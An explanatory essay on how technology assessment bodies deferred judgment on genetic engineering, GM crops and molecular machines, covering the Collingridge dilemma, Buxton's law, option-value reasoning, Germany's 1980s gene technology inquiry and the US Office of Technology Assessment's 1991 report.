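# When expert advisory bodies deferred judgment on fast-moving technologies, and what that cost

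## What it means to defer judgment on a technology

Technology assessment informs decision-makers about how a new technology is likely to affect society. Many parliaments and governments have a permanent technology assessment office, which advises but does not decide. Several times since the 1980s, these offices, other expert panels, or the politicians who listened to them have said it was too early to judge a technology. They have said this about genetic engineering, molecular machines, genetically modified (GM) crops and nanomaterials, and later about gene editing, social media and artificial intelligence (AI).

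A deferral is a statement or practice by which a body puts off judging a technology. It may or may not set a condition for returning to the question. A deferral ends with a verdict, which is a firm finding when it comes from experts and a binding rule or a refusal when it comes from politicians. The trigger is the event or finding that brings about the verdict. A long deferral is not always bad. Judging one requires some idea of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the body decided earlier or differently.

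### The offices and the people they serve

The US Congress set up the first parliamentary office for technology assessment. A House subcommittee began work on the idea in 1965, and its report of October 1966 introduced the term, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day* (2009). In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* Congress declared that neither the federal agencies nor its own arrangements gave it timely, independent information about the effects of technology. It therefore created the Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technologies. Six senators and six members of the House, half from each party, governed the office. A committee chair, the governing board or the director could request a study. Congress also told the office to identify where its assessments needed more research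 or data, so it could answer that too little was yet known, but it had to say what was missing.

Delvenne (2008), in *Nanotechnology in the framework of Parliamentary Technology Assessment*, traces parliamentary technology assessment offices to a suspicion of governments. From the 1970s, legislators in several countries noticed that ministers used their greater knowledge to push measures through before members could understand them, and to defend doing nothing. Parliaments therefore wanted their own experts partly to counter deferral. France founded an office in 1983, Denmark and the Netherlands in 1986, the European Parliament in 1987, Britain in 1989 and Germany in 1990. (Delvenne, Fallon and colleagues, in *From Bio to Nano*, date the Danish office to 1985.) The US Congress closed its own office in 1995.

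Delvenne, borrowing from the political scientist Thomas Petermann, divides the offices into instrumental ones, which only brief members of parliament and their committees, and discursive ones, which also run public debate. The French, British, German and European Parliament offices count as instrumental, and the Danish, Dutch, Swiss and Flemish ones as discursive. Laura Cruz-Castro and Luis Sanz-Menéndez preferred to ask who takes part, arguing that the labels mislead because a discursive office is also an instrument of its parliament and a briefing for members can start a public argument.

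Delvenne applies their question to three reports on nanotechnology. In France, two senators consulted outside experts and then wrote the report themselves. For the European Parliament, a researcher from a contracted institute reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists and tested the findings on other specialists at a workshop. The Danish Board of Technology used a questionnaire and group interviews to ask 29 citizens about their hopes and fears.

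The Danish method has an advantage when there is little evidence, because people can say what they would refuse before toxicologists have an answer. But Delvenne observes that the Danish report gave policy-makers little scientific data. In its account of a joint project of European offices, the German research academy Europäische Akademie (2004) cites critics who doubt that a few citizens can represent everyone who took no part.

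Neither sort of office usually chooses when to assess a technology. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) point out that someone in politics often has to initiate a parliamentary assessment, and that such assessment is separate from the laboratories developing the technology. They proposed including social scientists in research programmes from the start. Austria's nanotechnology programme suggests why. It began in 2003, and risk researchers at the University of Vienna suggested an accompanying assessment. According to the OECD's *Nine Technology Assessment Case Studies* (2023), the first safety projects came more than three years later. This delay was also a deferral, although no one had to announce it.

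### Five forms of deferral

Most deferrals take one of five forms, which differ mainly in what would bring the question back.

The simplest way to defer judgment is to call an assessment or a rule premature, which takes one sentence in a report or a minister's speech. Such a statement sets no date for a review and often doesn't specify what information is missing, so no one is obliged to look again.

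A moratorium is a halt on an activity for a set time or until somebody meets a condition. When a time limit expires, somebody has to renew the moratorium, lift it or let it lapse. The best-known moratorium in biology had no end date but was short. As Delvenne and colleagues recount, scientists who had learned in 1974 that they could alter genes halted the research because so much about it was uncertain. In 1975 some 140 specialists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety conditions on laboratory work. They settled containment but said very little about social effects, which the public disputed once products reached the market.

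Another form of deferral is a halt until a commissioned study reports, as with Britain's farm-scale trials of GM crops. Health services routinely do this under an "only in research" rule, paying for a new treatment only for patients in a study. Under a looser rule, they pay for the treatment more widely while data are collected. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, a proposal on how to evaluate new health technologies, lists Medicare in the United States and NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service on treatments, among those that have adopted such rules. This kind of halt has a natural end, provided that the study is designed to answer the question the decision depends on.

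Governments can also defer judgment by not saying whether an existing law covers a new technique, as the European Union did for years with gene-edited plants. This kind of deferral is hard to see from outside because no one announces it, but a company that cannot find out which rules apply to its product may well hold the product back.

The last form is "not until these conditions are met", as in expert statements on heritable human genome editing. How long such a deferral lasts depends on the conditions. Research can meet a demand for proof of safety, but no one has settled how much public agreement is enough, so a deferral that requires broad public agreement can last as long as a ban.

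Who defers matters as much as how, because more research may end a deferral by experts but will do little to end one by politicians. Experts defer when they think the evidence cannot support a finding. Politicians sometimes defer after they have received a finding, because the public is divided, an industry objects, or a coalition would split. Dates help to separate the two kinds of deferral. The time up to the first firm expert finding counts as expert deferral, and the time from then until a binding rule counts as political deferral.

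This separation is hard to maintain in practice. John Gibbons, the director of the US office, held that assessors give "no recommendations concerning what should be done" and supply information on what could be done. But Michael Decker and Miltos Ladikas, who introduce the Europäische Akademie volume, argue that assessors make value judgments throughout, as they choose which effects count as relevant and by what criteria. An expert who calls the evidence insufficient has also decided how much would be enough, which depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

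### The dilemma of control and Buxton's law

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of this general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), calling it the dilemma of control. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," but once the need is plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

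Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's main example, the motor car. In 1908 people could still have changed the car's design and use easily, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or the car's effects on social life. Those effects are now well known, but people can do little about them quickly. Other technologies come to depend on an established one, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, gives a political explanation, attributing the loss of control to the groups that gather around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

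Collingridge proposed a remedy for the dilemma, though people often cite the dilemma alone. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that scholars cite Collingridge far more than they engage with the arguments. Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless and advised making decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly, does little harm while it lasts and is cheap to undo. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that early on no one can tell how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have priced the equipment to monitor it either. But Croy also doubts that ignorance is usually so complete. An electric car in 1990 was new, yet forecasters could say far more about its consequences than anyone could have said about the motor car in 1908.

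If Croy is right, as seems fair for most technologies, the useful question about a deferral is how fast the body gains knowledge compared with how fast it loses leverage, since the two may not happen at the same speed. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until harm may have been done.

Health economists met a related problem in the early 1980s while studying the effects and costs of heart transplants for Britain's health department, which was deciding whether to expand its existing programme. Surgeons kept changing the technique during the evaluation. This experience led to Buxton's law, named after Martin Buxton, who led the study. Under this law, as Drummond and Banta (2009) explain in *Health technology assessment in the United Kingdom*, any evaluation of a new technology seems premature "until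 suddenly it's too late".

Buxton's law differs from Collingridge's dilemma in that the chance to gather knowledge can also be lost. Collingridge assumed that the knowledge would eventually arrive, but too late to act on. The standard example of Buxton's law is keyhole surgery to remove the gall bladder. According to *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis*, a review of surgical trials, the technique spread fast and haphazardly, and randomised trials came only after much of the profession was already convinced. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA* explains that evidence becomes scarce at that stage because the commercial interest in collecting it fades and doctors find it harder to justify randomly assigning patients to the older treatment. The statistician's answer, which goes back to Thomas Chalmers, is to randomise from the first patient, but this is seldom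 easy to arrange. *NICE's early value assessment*, a commentary on recent practice, treats the law as a current scheduling problem, since there is no evidence to assess early on, and by the time there is, there may be more competing products than the timetable allows.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a way to tell whether a particular delay is worthwhile, which neither Collingridge nor Buxton supplies. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, showed that there can be a gain in waiting to learn more before making an irreversible choice. This gain is called the option value of waiting, or "quasi-option value" in environmental economics, where "option value" already had another meaning. The usual illustration is a forest, which its owner can clear next year if it turns out to hold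 nothing of value but cannot restore after clearing it this year.

The same reasoning works for a technology, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a technology brings a benefit *b* of 10 in each of two periods. There is a probability *p* of 0.2 that it also causes an irreversible harm *H* of 100, which appears in the second period and eliminates that period's benefit.

Adopting now yields 10 in the first period. In the second, it either yields another 10, with probability 0.8, or loses 100, with probability 0.2. The expected total is 10 + 8 − 20 = −2.

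A decision-maker who waits one period and learns the truth gains nothing in the first period. In the second, they adopt the technology only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

A decision-maker who learns nothing while waiting faces the same gamble with one period fewer to benefit from the technology. Adopting late would be worth 8 − 20 = −12, so the sensible decision-maker declines and gets 0, the same as from refusing at the start.

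Different chances of harm give different answers:

| Chance of harm | Adopt now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.15 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −2 | 8 | 0 |

In general, adopting now is worth *b* + (1 − *p*)*b* − *pH*, and waiting and learning is worth (1 − *p*)*b*. The difference is *b* − *pH*. Waiting gives up one period's benefit, *b*, and avoids the expected harm, *pH*, so it is the better choice only if it produces information and *pH* exceeds *b*. With these numbers, *pH* exceeds *b* when the chance of harm is above one in ten.

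In the middle row, at 0.15, adoption has a positive expected value and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Waiting is still worth more than twice as much, because it lets the decision-maker learn more first.

Economists disagree somewhat about how widely the result applies. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, restate what the 1974 papers proved: the case for delay holds when the future is uncertain, the step is irreversible and learning is possible, provided that the choice is all or nothing or that benefits rise in a straight line. For choices of degree, such as how much to build, Larry Epstein and others found conditions under which the prospect of learning can count against delay. Narain and colleagues think these exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. On the size of the gain from delay, the OECD's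 *Quasi-option value* reports a study of Costa Rican forest in which the option value was real but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary benefits correctly. It also notes an estimate by Justus Wesseler that postponing GM crops in Europe had a positive option value.

The example assumes that learning is free and certain, which it rarely is. Suppose instead that a study raises no false alarms but catches a real harm only some of the time. With *p* at 0.2, a study that misses the harm more than four times in ten is worthless, because even after an all-clear the remaining risk outweighs the benefit and the decision-maker should still decline. If the study catches the harm nine times in ten, waiting is worth 6. A weak study can therefore take up a period without changing the decision.

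Some harms appear only when a technology is in use, and people learn little about them while it is kept off the market. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if regulators learn from real use, the argument for delay generally becomes one for faster adoption, especially where adoption can be reversed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also model a society that learns about risks over time, but they favour a gradual start. The two papers differ on how regulators learn. Gans assumes that use itself reveals the harms, so restricting use slows learning. Which assumption fits depends on the technology, since a toxicologist can test a particle in a dish but no laboratory can show how a social network affects a generation of teenagers.

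### Three costs to look for

The example also assumes that the technology goes unused during the wait, which is not true of many deferrals. If a body calls a rule premature while companies go on selling the product, society has adopted the technology. In the table's bottom row, the result is then the −2 for adopting, not the 8 for waiting. The OECD chapter raises a similar difficulty about climate policy, where warming and its damage grow during the wait, so both acting and waiting have irreversible effects.

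What is lost by deferring judgment therefore depends on what people do in the meantime. If a halt stops use, the main loss is the benefits people would have had. In medicine, for instance, patients go without a treatment that later proves effective. In the example, the loss is the 10 from the first period, and the halt is worthwhile only if the expected harm was larger.

When a technology stays in use while a body defers judgment, the effect to look for is harm in the meantime. This harm is hard to count because the missing study is often the one that would have measured it. Some of it might also have happened under an early rule, so only the additional harm can be attributed to the deferral.

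Finally, deferring judgment can reduce the power to shape the technology, which was Collingridge's concern. The two-period example leaves this loss out, and it can grow even when no one is hurt. Smith and van Zwanenberg, in *Governing Nanomaterials and Other Emergent Technologies*, list the warning signs that Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution proposed: long lead times, heavy capital investment, large production units, big infrastructure needs, resistance to criticism, exaggerated claims, hubris, and widespread uncontrolled release into the environment. They like the list but suspect that, apart from uncontrolled release, the signs may simply describe successful technologies. If so, the list will not identify the few technologies that need early attention, though it can still help date when a particular technology became hard to change.

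## Germany's parliamentary inquiry into genetic engineering, 1984 to 1990

West German politicians had already put off one decision about genetic engineering before the Bundestag took up the subject. The research ministry's safety guidelines came into force in 1978 but bound only state institutions. The ministry then considered a law that would also bind private companies, held a hearing in 1979, and dropped the idea in 1981. *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1994), from the Bundestag's assessment office, recounts this history. Few people outside science and industry took much notice, but in 1989 a court stopped a factory because there was no such law.

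### The inquiry commission

A wider public debate began in 1984. That spring two opposition parties asked the Bundestag for an inquiry commission, a temporary body in which outside experts vote alongside members of parliament. The Greens wanted it to draw up measures for stopping genetic experiments, along with a list of exceptions that the state could revoke. The Social Democrats (SPD) wanted a broad study of ecological, economic, legal and social effects. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can force such an inquiry, so the SPD could have insisted on its own wording. According to the sociologist Bernhard Gill's *Die Bundestags-Enquete zur Gentechnik* (1991), it instead agreed a joint brief with the governing Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU).

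The parties expected different things from the inquiry. Wolf-Michael Catenhusen, the SPD member who later chaired the commission, saw a chance for parliament to shape the technology because opposing camps had not yet formed in society. Collingridge described this early stage, when change is still easy. Neumeister, a Christian Democrat, hoped the inquiry would win public acceptance for the technology. Hickel, for the Greens, warned that politicians appoint commissions to look as if they are acting when they do not want to act.

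Seventeen people sat on the commission. Nine were members of parliament: four from the CDU/CSU, three from the SPD, one from the Greens, and one from the Free Democrats, who governed with the CDU/CSU. The outside experts were a physician, the genetic engineer Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, a lawyer, the philosopher of science Wolfgang van den Daele, a Catholic theologian, and representatives of the chemical workers' union, the pharmaceutical industry and the medical association. None came from the Greens' list. The Greens had more say in choosing the research staff, who could attend meetings but speak only when a member questioned them.

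Between August 1984 and December 1986 the commission met 55 times, mostly in private, and its working groups met another 46 times. Members divided the subject into six fields of application, including medicines, farming and intervention in human genes. They agreed to collect facts first and leave the contested judgments for later, and did not turn to those judgments until the second half of 1986, the last fifth of the time available. Small groups then wrote the recommendations, some of which conflicted with the staff's findings. The staff reported that a large gain in one trait in livestock comes at the expense of the animal's health, but the working group recommended genetic methods in animal production without objection.

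The commission delivered its report in January 1987. Gill counts 150 recommendations in it, while the government counted almost 200. The Greens' member rejected the majority report on every essential point.

### The moratorium on releasing microorganisms

The commission's one real deferral was its proposal for a five-year ban on releasing genetically modified microorganisms into the environment. The proposal grew out of an argument about what evidence to admit. The biologist Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker told members that genetic engineering was dangerous because it would succeed, and people would then spread the engineered organisms and reduce the genetic diversity of farmland. Members found this too theoretical, and van den Daele asked whether it could predict the result of any experiment. They decided not to commission a fuller study from Weizsäcker and sent ten scientists questions only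 about biological hazards.

Nearly all the ecologists on the list still urged caution. They answered that biologists can hardly predict the effects of introducing an ordinary foreign species to a region, and that such introductions had caused serious problems.

Members from the governing parties and from industry then gave up some of their opening positions and accepted the halt. Gill calls this a learning process, a term he takes from Hohlfeld, a member of the commission's staff, and thinks the narrow technical framing made it possible. Supporters of genetic engineering could concede that bacteria are hard to predict and still hold that the technology was desirable. Almost everyone also wanted an agreed report. These members probably gave up little by accepting the moratorium. In 1986 the government had told the Bundestag that its guidelines already forbade releases in principle, and that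 releases under the approval procedure posed no additional danger, so the moratorium would mainly have ended the exceptions.

The moratorium did not cover plants (the European Union did not halt new GM crops until 1998). The main reason seems to be what German safety researchers call *Rückholbarkeit*, the ability to get an organism back. An expert group of the Bavarian government, which the assessment office quoted at length, treated this as the decisive test for any release, because a released organism has to survive long enough to do its job. The group said only that recall obviously works differently for microorganisms than for plants. Researchers can find and dig up the plants in a trial field, whereas bacteria are invisible, multiply quickly and exchange genes with their neighbours.

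Abroad, the proposal sounded harsher than it was. The journalist Dede Williams described it as a total ban in *In West Germany, Biotechnology Faces Its Day Of Reckoning* and reported that scientists feared for their experiments.

### Parliament's refusal

The chemical industry association, the German Research Foundation and the central commission for biological safety, which advised the government on genetic work, all objected to the five-year moratorium on releasing microorganisms. The Greens thought it too narrow, and in August 1987 they moved for an immediate halt to releases of every kind of organism, at least until the Bundestag had dealt with the inquiry's advice on releases. At a hearing in March 1988 the invited experts broadly accepted that advice and disagreed only about the moratorium, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung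 und Technologie* (1989). In June the research committee rejected the Greens' motion, arguing in part that animals, plants, microorganisms and viruses each needed separate assessment. In November the health committee advised dropping the moratorium.

The Bundestag voted on the commission's recommendations on 26 October 1989, according to its *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1992). The governing majority adopted most of them but not the moratorium, which the SPD kept in a minority motion. The commission had taken two and a half years to recommend the moratorium, and parliament rejected it almost three years later.

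By then more than half of the five years had passed. Gill observed in 1991 that the period had nearly ended without visible conflict, and suspected that industry and researchers had objected more to outside interference than to losing any project. If so, the halt would have held back little work. It is impossible to tell whether it would have prevented any harm.

The first release in Germany came in 1990, when researchers planted modified petunias in Cologne. The moratorium did not cover plants, so it would not have stopped them. The flowers' colours varied in ways the researchers had not predicted, and they planned another release for the summer of 1991 to find out why. Gill took this as evidence against safety forecasts that assume scientists can predict how a released organism behaves. The failed prediction supports that argument, but an unexpected petal colour is not a harm.

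### The Hoechst case and the Act of 1990

The costliest delay of these years was to an insulin plant and had nothing to do with the moratorium. Hoechst, a chemical and pharmaceutical company in Frankfurt, wanted to make human insulin with modified bacteria kept inside a closed plant. In 1985 the Greens joined the government of the state of Hesse and for a time blocked the building permits, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011), which summarises research by Klaus Weber, Hayagreeva Rao and L. G. Thomas. Environmental groups later delayed a test plant. Williams's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany* reported that the quarrel drew attention to the lack of binding rules for such plants, and that Hoechst's chairman called the setback "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

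Hesse wanted a legal basis for approving the plant. At its initiative, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, brought genetic production partly under pollution law in September 1988. Permits for new plants now required public proceedings. Many citizens objected, and the licensing offices knew little about the technology. One Deutscher Bundestag paper describes how officials turned to the central biosafety commission for answers, though no one had defined its powers in licensing. For a while no plant could get a permit. Industry had opposed a law on genetic engineering but now pressed for one, and the government produced a first draft in spring 1989.

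In November 1989 the Hessian administrative court sided with a group of citizens and ordered Hoechst to stop building at once. Until parliament expressly allowed gene technology, the judges ruled, "plants using genetic technology may not be constructed and operated", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. (The assessment office's study dates the ruling to 1988, apparently by mistake.) The judges treated the lack of a law as a prohibition, though a technology can usually go ahead when politicians decline to legislate. The 1981 decision to do without a law, which had spared the industry regulation, now worked against it.

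The legislative process ended on 11 May 1990, six months after the ruling. The Genetic Engineering Act gave the safety rules for laboratories, factories and releases the force of law, and deliberate offenders faced up to five years in prison.

The ruling probably affected when the Act was passed more than whether it was passed. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht des Bundesministers für Jugend, Familie, Frauen und Gesundheit über gesetzliche Regelungen* (1989), the health minister had already concluded that a law was necessary. Industry had promised to follow the guidelines, but the minister argued that a promise could not replace preventive and enforceable control, and that European directives then in preparation would require a law anyway. The report also says that a legislature may not use unfinished science as a reason either to do nothing or to ban a new technology outright.

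Hoechst waited about four more years after the Act for approval to build and run its plant. The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994) dates the approval to June 1994, when the application had been pending for more than two years and about nine years had passed since the first blocked permits. Only about six months of the four and a half years between the court's order and the approval came before the Act, so an earlier law would have removed one obstacle but might not have brought a quick permit.

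No one seems to have put a price on the delay. Williams gave the project's cost as $40 million and The Pharma Letter as $66.8 million, but the two sums may cover different parts of the works, so the difference does not measure the cost of waiting. Weber and colleagues offer better evidence in their study of six companies that made up 80 per cent of Germany's research-intensive drug industry between 1980 and 1990. In 1988 Hoechst decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany, to avoid slow approvals and bad publicity. Bayer set up production in Berkeley, and BASF put its research in Boston. These moves separated biotechnology from the companies' development and marketing staff, which slowed new products.

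Only part of that loss was due to the missing law. Hoechst made its choice a year before the court ruled. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim faced the same protests and did better, because they made mostly drugs and had no chemicals business to fall back on. The researchers blame the uncertainty that the protest movement created inside the diversified companies. An earlier law might have reduced that uncertainty, but it would not have ended the protests.

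The Act also drew complaints. In November 1992 the Bundestag's research committee called Germany's rules the strictest among the industrial nations and warned that companies were moving research and production abroad. It said no large foreign company had yet invested in genetic engineering in Germany, while some had in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. At a hearing in February 1992, however, two experts from industry had said the Act did not need amending. Parliament loosened it in 1993, partly to spare German research and industry a competitive disadvantage, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung des Ausschusses für Gesundheit* (1993).

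### Gill's charge of a non-decision

Gill calls the inquiry a lesson in political non-decision, arguing that the commission broke genetic engineering into so many technical questions that nobody had to ask whether society wanted it. Critics had to prove specific dangers, but supporters did not have to prove a need. When the Greens asked for a comparison with organic farming, a Christian Democrat replied that alternatives were worth considering only where genetic engineering showed high risks. The commission left the comparison to the government, as the last of its farming recommendations. The Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute in Freiburg, had earlier accused the commission of wasting the chance for an open debate before the technology arrived, according to Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst's press review *1987*.

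Van den Daele, who had sat on the commission, admitted much of this and defended it. The members had wanted legislation, and had given up deeper analysis so that jointly backed proposals would have the best chance in parliament. Van den Daele also pointed out that little research existed on the social and economic effects, and that no hearing could make up for that in a few weeks. An earlier inquiry into nuclear power had compared alternatives, but the commission could not easily do the same, because nuclear power stations serve one purpose that other sources can also serve, while genetic engineering has uses in many fields.

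The outcome only partly supports this defence. Committees copied most of the recommendations into the resolution of October 1989, and safety rules became law. But consensus failed on the moratorium, where the governing side had made its biggest concession. In its 1990 report on how it would carry out the resolution, the government often described what was already happening, and it contradicted the Bundestag where members had asked for restrictions. Gill credits citizens' groups, the Bundesrat and the courts with the law, and the sequence of events supports this.

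Still, "non-decision" describes the Bundestag and the government better than it describes the commission. The commission called for binding rules in 1987, when the government, industry and the research organisations opposed them. If they had accepted that advice, Hoechst might have had a law to build under before the case reached court.

### Two models of risk

In May 1990, the month the Act passed, the Bundestag's research committee asked its new assessment office for a study of biological safety. The office's researchers finished it in August 1993, and it appeared in March 1994. They traced the scientific dispute to two ways of judging a modified organism.

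Under the "additive" model, the risk of an engineered organism follows from the known hazards of its parts: the recipient organism, the inserted gene, and the vector that carries the gene in. A harmless bacterium given a harmless gene should therefore remain harmless. Supporters pointed to hundreds of thousands of experiments worldwide that had revealed no new kind of danger. In American trials, volunteers swallowed a weakened laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which survived for only two to eight days and did not pass on its DNA.

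The "synergistic" model is based on the fact that a gene's effect depends on its position and on the genes and conditions around it, so moving a gene may have effects that can't be predicted from the parts alone. The best-known example is a safety strain of *E. coli* that received genes from a soil bacterium and unexpectedly began to make the dye indigo. Critics also noted that trials with different designs had produced opposite results on gene transfer.

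Supporters of the additive model replied that the synergistic model amounted to a ban. If any change might set off incalculable harm, only a laboratory from which nothing ever escapes would be safe, and no such laboratory exists. But supporters of the synergistic model held only that assessors should consider a transferred gene's new context, not that every such gene is dangerous. By the end of the 1980s, American molecular biologists and ecologists had moved closer to agreement. In 1989 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed three questions to ask before a release: whether scientists know the organism and the environment well, whether they can confine the organism, and what it might do if it persists or spreads.

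If the additive model is right, scientists would learn little from a halt, because they already know the parts. If the synergistic model is right, they have much to learn, but they can learn some of it only by watching the organism in the environment, which a halt on releases forbids. A moratorium therefore needs a research programme that can produce results from contained experiments. In July 1987 the research ministry announced that safety research made it possible to handle genetic engineering without danger. Members of the Bundestag asked how this fitted with the inquiry's finding, six months earlier, that much research was still needed. The assessment office still found gaps in 1993.

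### The 2025 proposal on modified microorganisms

The European Commission reopened the question in 2025 with a proposal to bring some modified microorganisms to market faster. A microorganism would not need the usual environmental risk assessment if its species has "qualified presumption of safety" status, which the European Food Safety Authority gives to microorganisms with a good record, and if it carries no "genes of concern". Approvals would have no time limit, and companies would not always have to supply a method for detecting the organism. The Commission could later change the criteria itself.

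Testbiotech's *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag für eine Richtlinie des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026) urges lawmakers to reject the proposed directive. Testbiotech, a German organisation critical of genetic engineering, argues that the EU has hardly any experience with releasing modified microorganisms, especially as fertilisers or pesticides or to clean up pollution. The safety status dates from 2005 and was meant for food and feed, not for spraying living bacteria over fields. The food authority considers such organisms safe if they and their functions already occur where people release them. Testbiotech replies that climate change alters the microbial communities in those places, and that modified strains may interact with one another. It adds that without detection methods, authorities could hardly gather the evidence needed to withdraw an approval.

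The two sides largely repeat the additive and synergistic positions of the 1980s. Testbiotech has an interest in strict regulation, but its point about the lack of experience is hard to dismiss, even though that lack is partly a result of caution. It suggests allowing releases, if at all, only for basic research, under controlled conditions and with close monitoring of how the organisms persist and spread. Such trials would supply some of the missing knowledge about releases, which the 1987 moratorium could not have done.

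## The US Office of Technology Assessment on molecular machines, 1991

In November 1991, eighteen months after Germany's Genetic Engineering Act, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment gave its opinion on molecular machines. Unlike the organisms the Bundestag had debated, which researchers already kept in their laboratories, these machines did not yet exist.

The idea came mainly from Eric Drexler, an American engineer, who set it out in a scientific paper in 1981 and a popular book, *Engines of Creation*, in 1986. Living cells already contain molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, links amino acids into a protein in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Drexler proposed that people could design machines of roughly that size, called assemblers, to bond atoms into any stable pattern a program specified. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), an overview by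 the American charity evaluator GiveWell, quotes the book's claim that assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist".

An assembler could also build other assemblers, so the idea attracted both promises and fears. Proponents expected flawless materials, control of pollution and almost limitless computing power. They also warned of weapons more powerful than nuclear bombs, and of machines that would copy themselves uncontrollably until they reduced the earth to "gray goo".

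### Two pages in a report on chips

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Miniaturization Technologies* (1991) is mostly about computer chips, sensors and tiny motors, and covers molecular machines in a two-page box. The office included them because people including Susan Hadden and colleagues at the University of Texas wanted the government to monitor the field and pay for research. Drexler and Ralph Merkle of Xerox, both proponents of molecular machines, attended the office's workshop in February 1991 and reviewed the draft.

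The office listed several physical obstacles. The only tools that could handle single molecules were instruments like the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp tip over a surface. IBM researchers had used one to spell the company's name in xenon atoms, but no one had yet built even a simple molecule this way. Machines so small would also be vulnerable to radiation and to thermal noise, the constant jostling of atoms by heat. They would also have to connect to something much larger so that people could program them.

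To find out what other scientists thought, the office's staff searched for articles that cited Drexler's 1981 paper or an earlier lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. Many researchers they contacted were sceptical, but hardly any had published their criticism. The office suggested that scientists are reluctant to denounce new ideas in print. Researchers may also have seen no reason to spend time on a proposal without experiments. The lack of published criticism left the office with few arguments it could test.

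The OTA therefore declined to rule on feasibility. It noted that the laws of nature also permit steam-powered computers and interstellar travel. Proponents expected molecular machines in 10 to 30 years, while others said centuries or "never". Drexler's estimate for a first step, the "protoassembler" (a molecular machine that can make other molecular machines), was the earliest, at 5 to 10 years.

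The office was more definite about regulation, which it said "at this stage would be premature", might hamper research and had uncertain advantages. It said that few people worked on the precursor technologies, that they knew about the possible dangers, and that no federal agency had received a research proposal. It advised reconsidering regulation if the technology came closer to reality, and suggested the first protoassembler as a possible milestone.

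### Whether the milestone could have worked

Unlike most bodies that call a rule premature, the office named an event that should reopen the question, so later readers could tell whether the deferral should have ended. But it set no date for an interim review and made no one responsible for watching for the event.

The specialists GiveWell interviewed in 2015 thought a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities would be extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer, unless someone developed the technology in secret. They disagreed about how plausible a secret project was.

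It is harder to say whether the milestone would have come too late. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler calculated that mature systems could double their own productive equipment in under 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. At that rate, with enough materials and energy, one kilogram of equipment would grow to a thousand tonnes after 20 doublings, in a little over two days, which is faster than any legislature works. A protoassembler would be far cruder, though. Drexler's preferred route starts with a device that works in solution and builds with biological molecules, so years might pass between the first protoassembler and anything dangerous.

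The office could have picked an earlier milestone, such as the first molecule built with a microscope tip, which one IBM researcher thought was a reasonable near-term expectation. That would have given more warning but also false alarms. By 2000, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues had used such a tip to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction, but a review at that point would have found nothing to regulate.

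The milestone had another weakness, which came to light in 2004. In a paper that year, Drexler concluded that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). It could instead use desktop factories with many tiny devices fixed in place. Such a factory might make dangerous products even if no one had ever built a free-standing protoassembler, so officials waiting for one could miss the danger.

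### Congress closes the office

Four years after the report, the office no longer existed. Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, and in December their senators voted to recommend abolishing the office. Senator Mack, who had co-written the recommendation, took over the subcommittee that set its budget. According to the office's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), it became a symbol of the new leadership's ability to shrink government. It had 190 jobs and a budget of $22 million, under 2 per cent of what Congress spent on its own branch.

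The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) sets out three main complaints from the office's opponents. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee, praised the office's work but argued that other agencies could do it. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee, said its reports often arrived after Congress had decided. Conservatives also suspected bias, chiefly because of the office's critical study of the missile shield President Reagan proposed in 1983. Senator Jesse Helms called that work "both pernicious and distorted".

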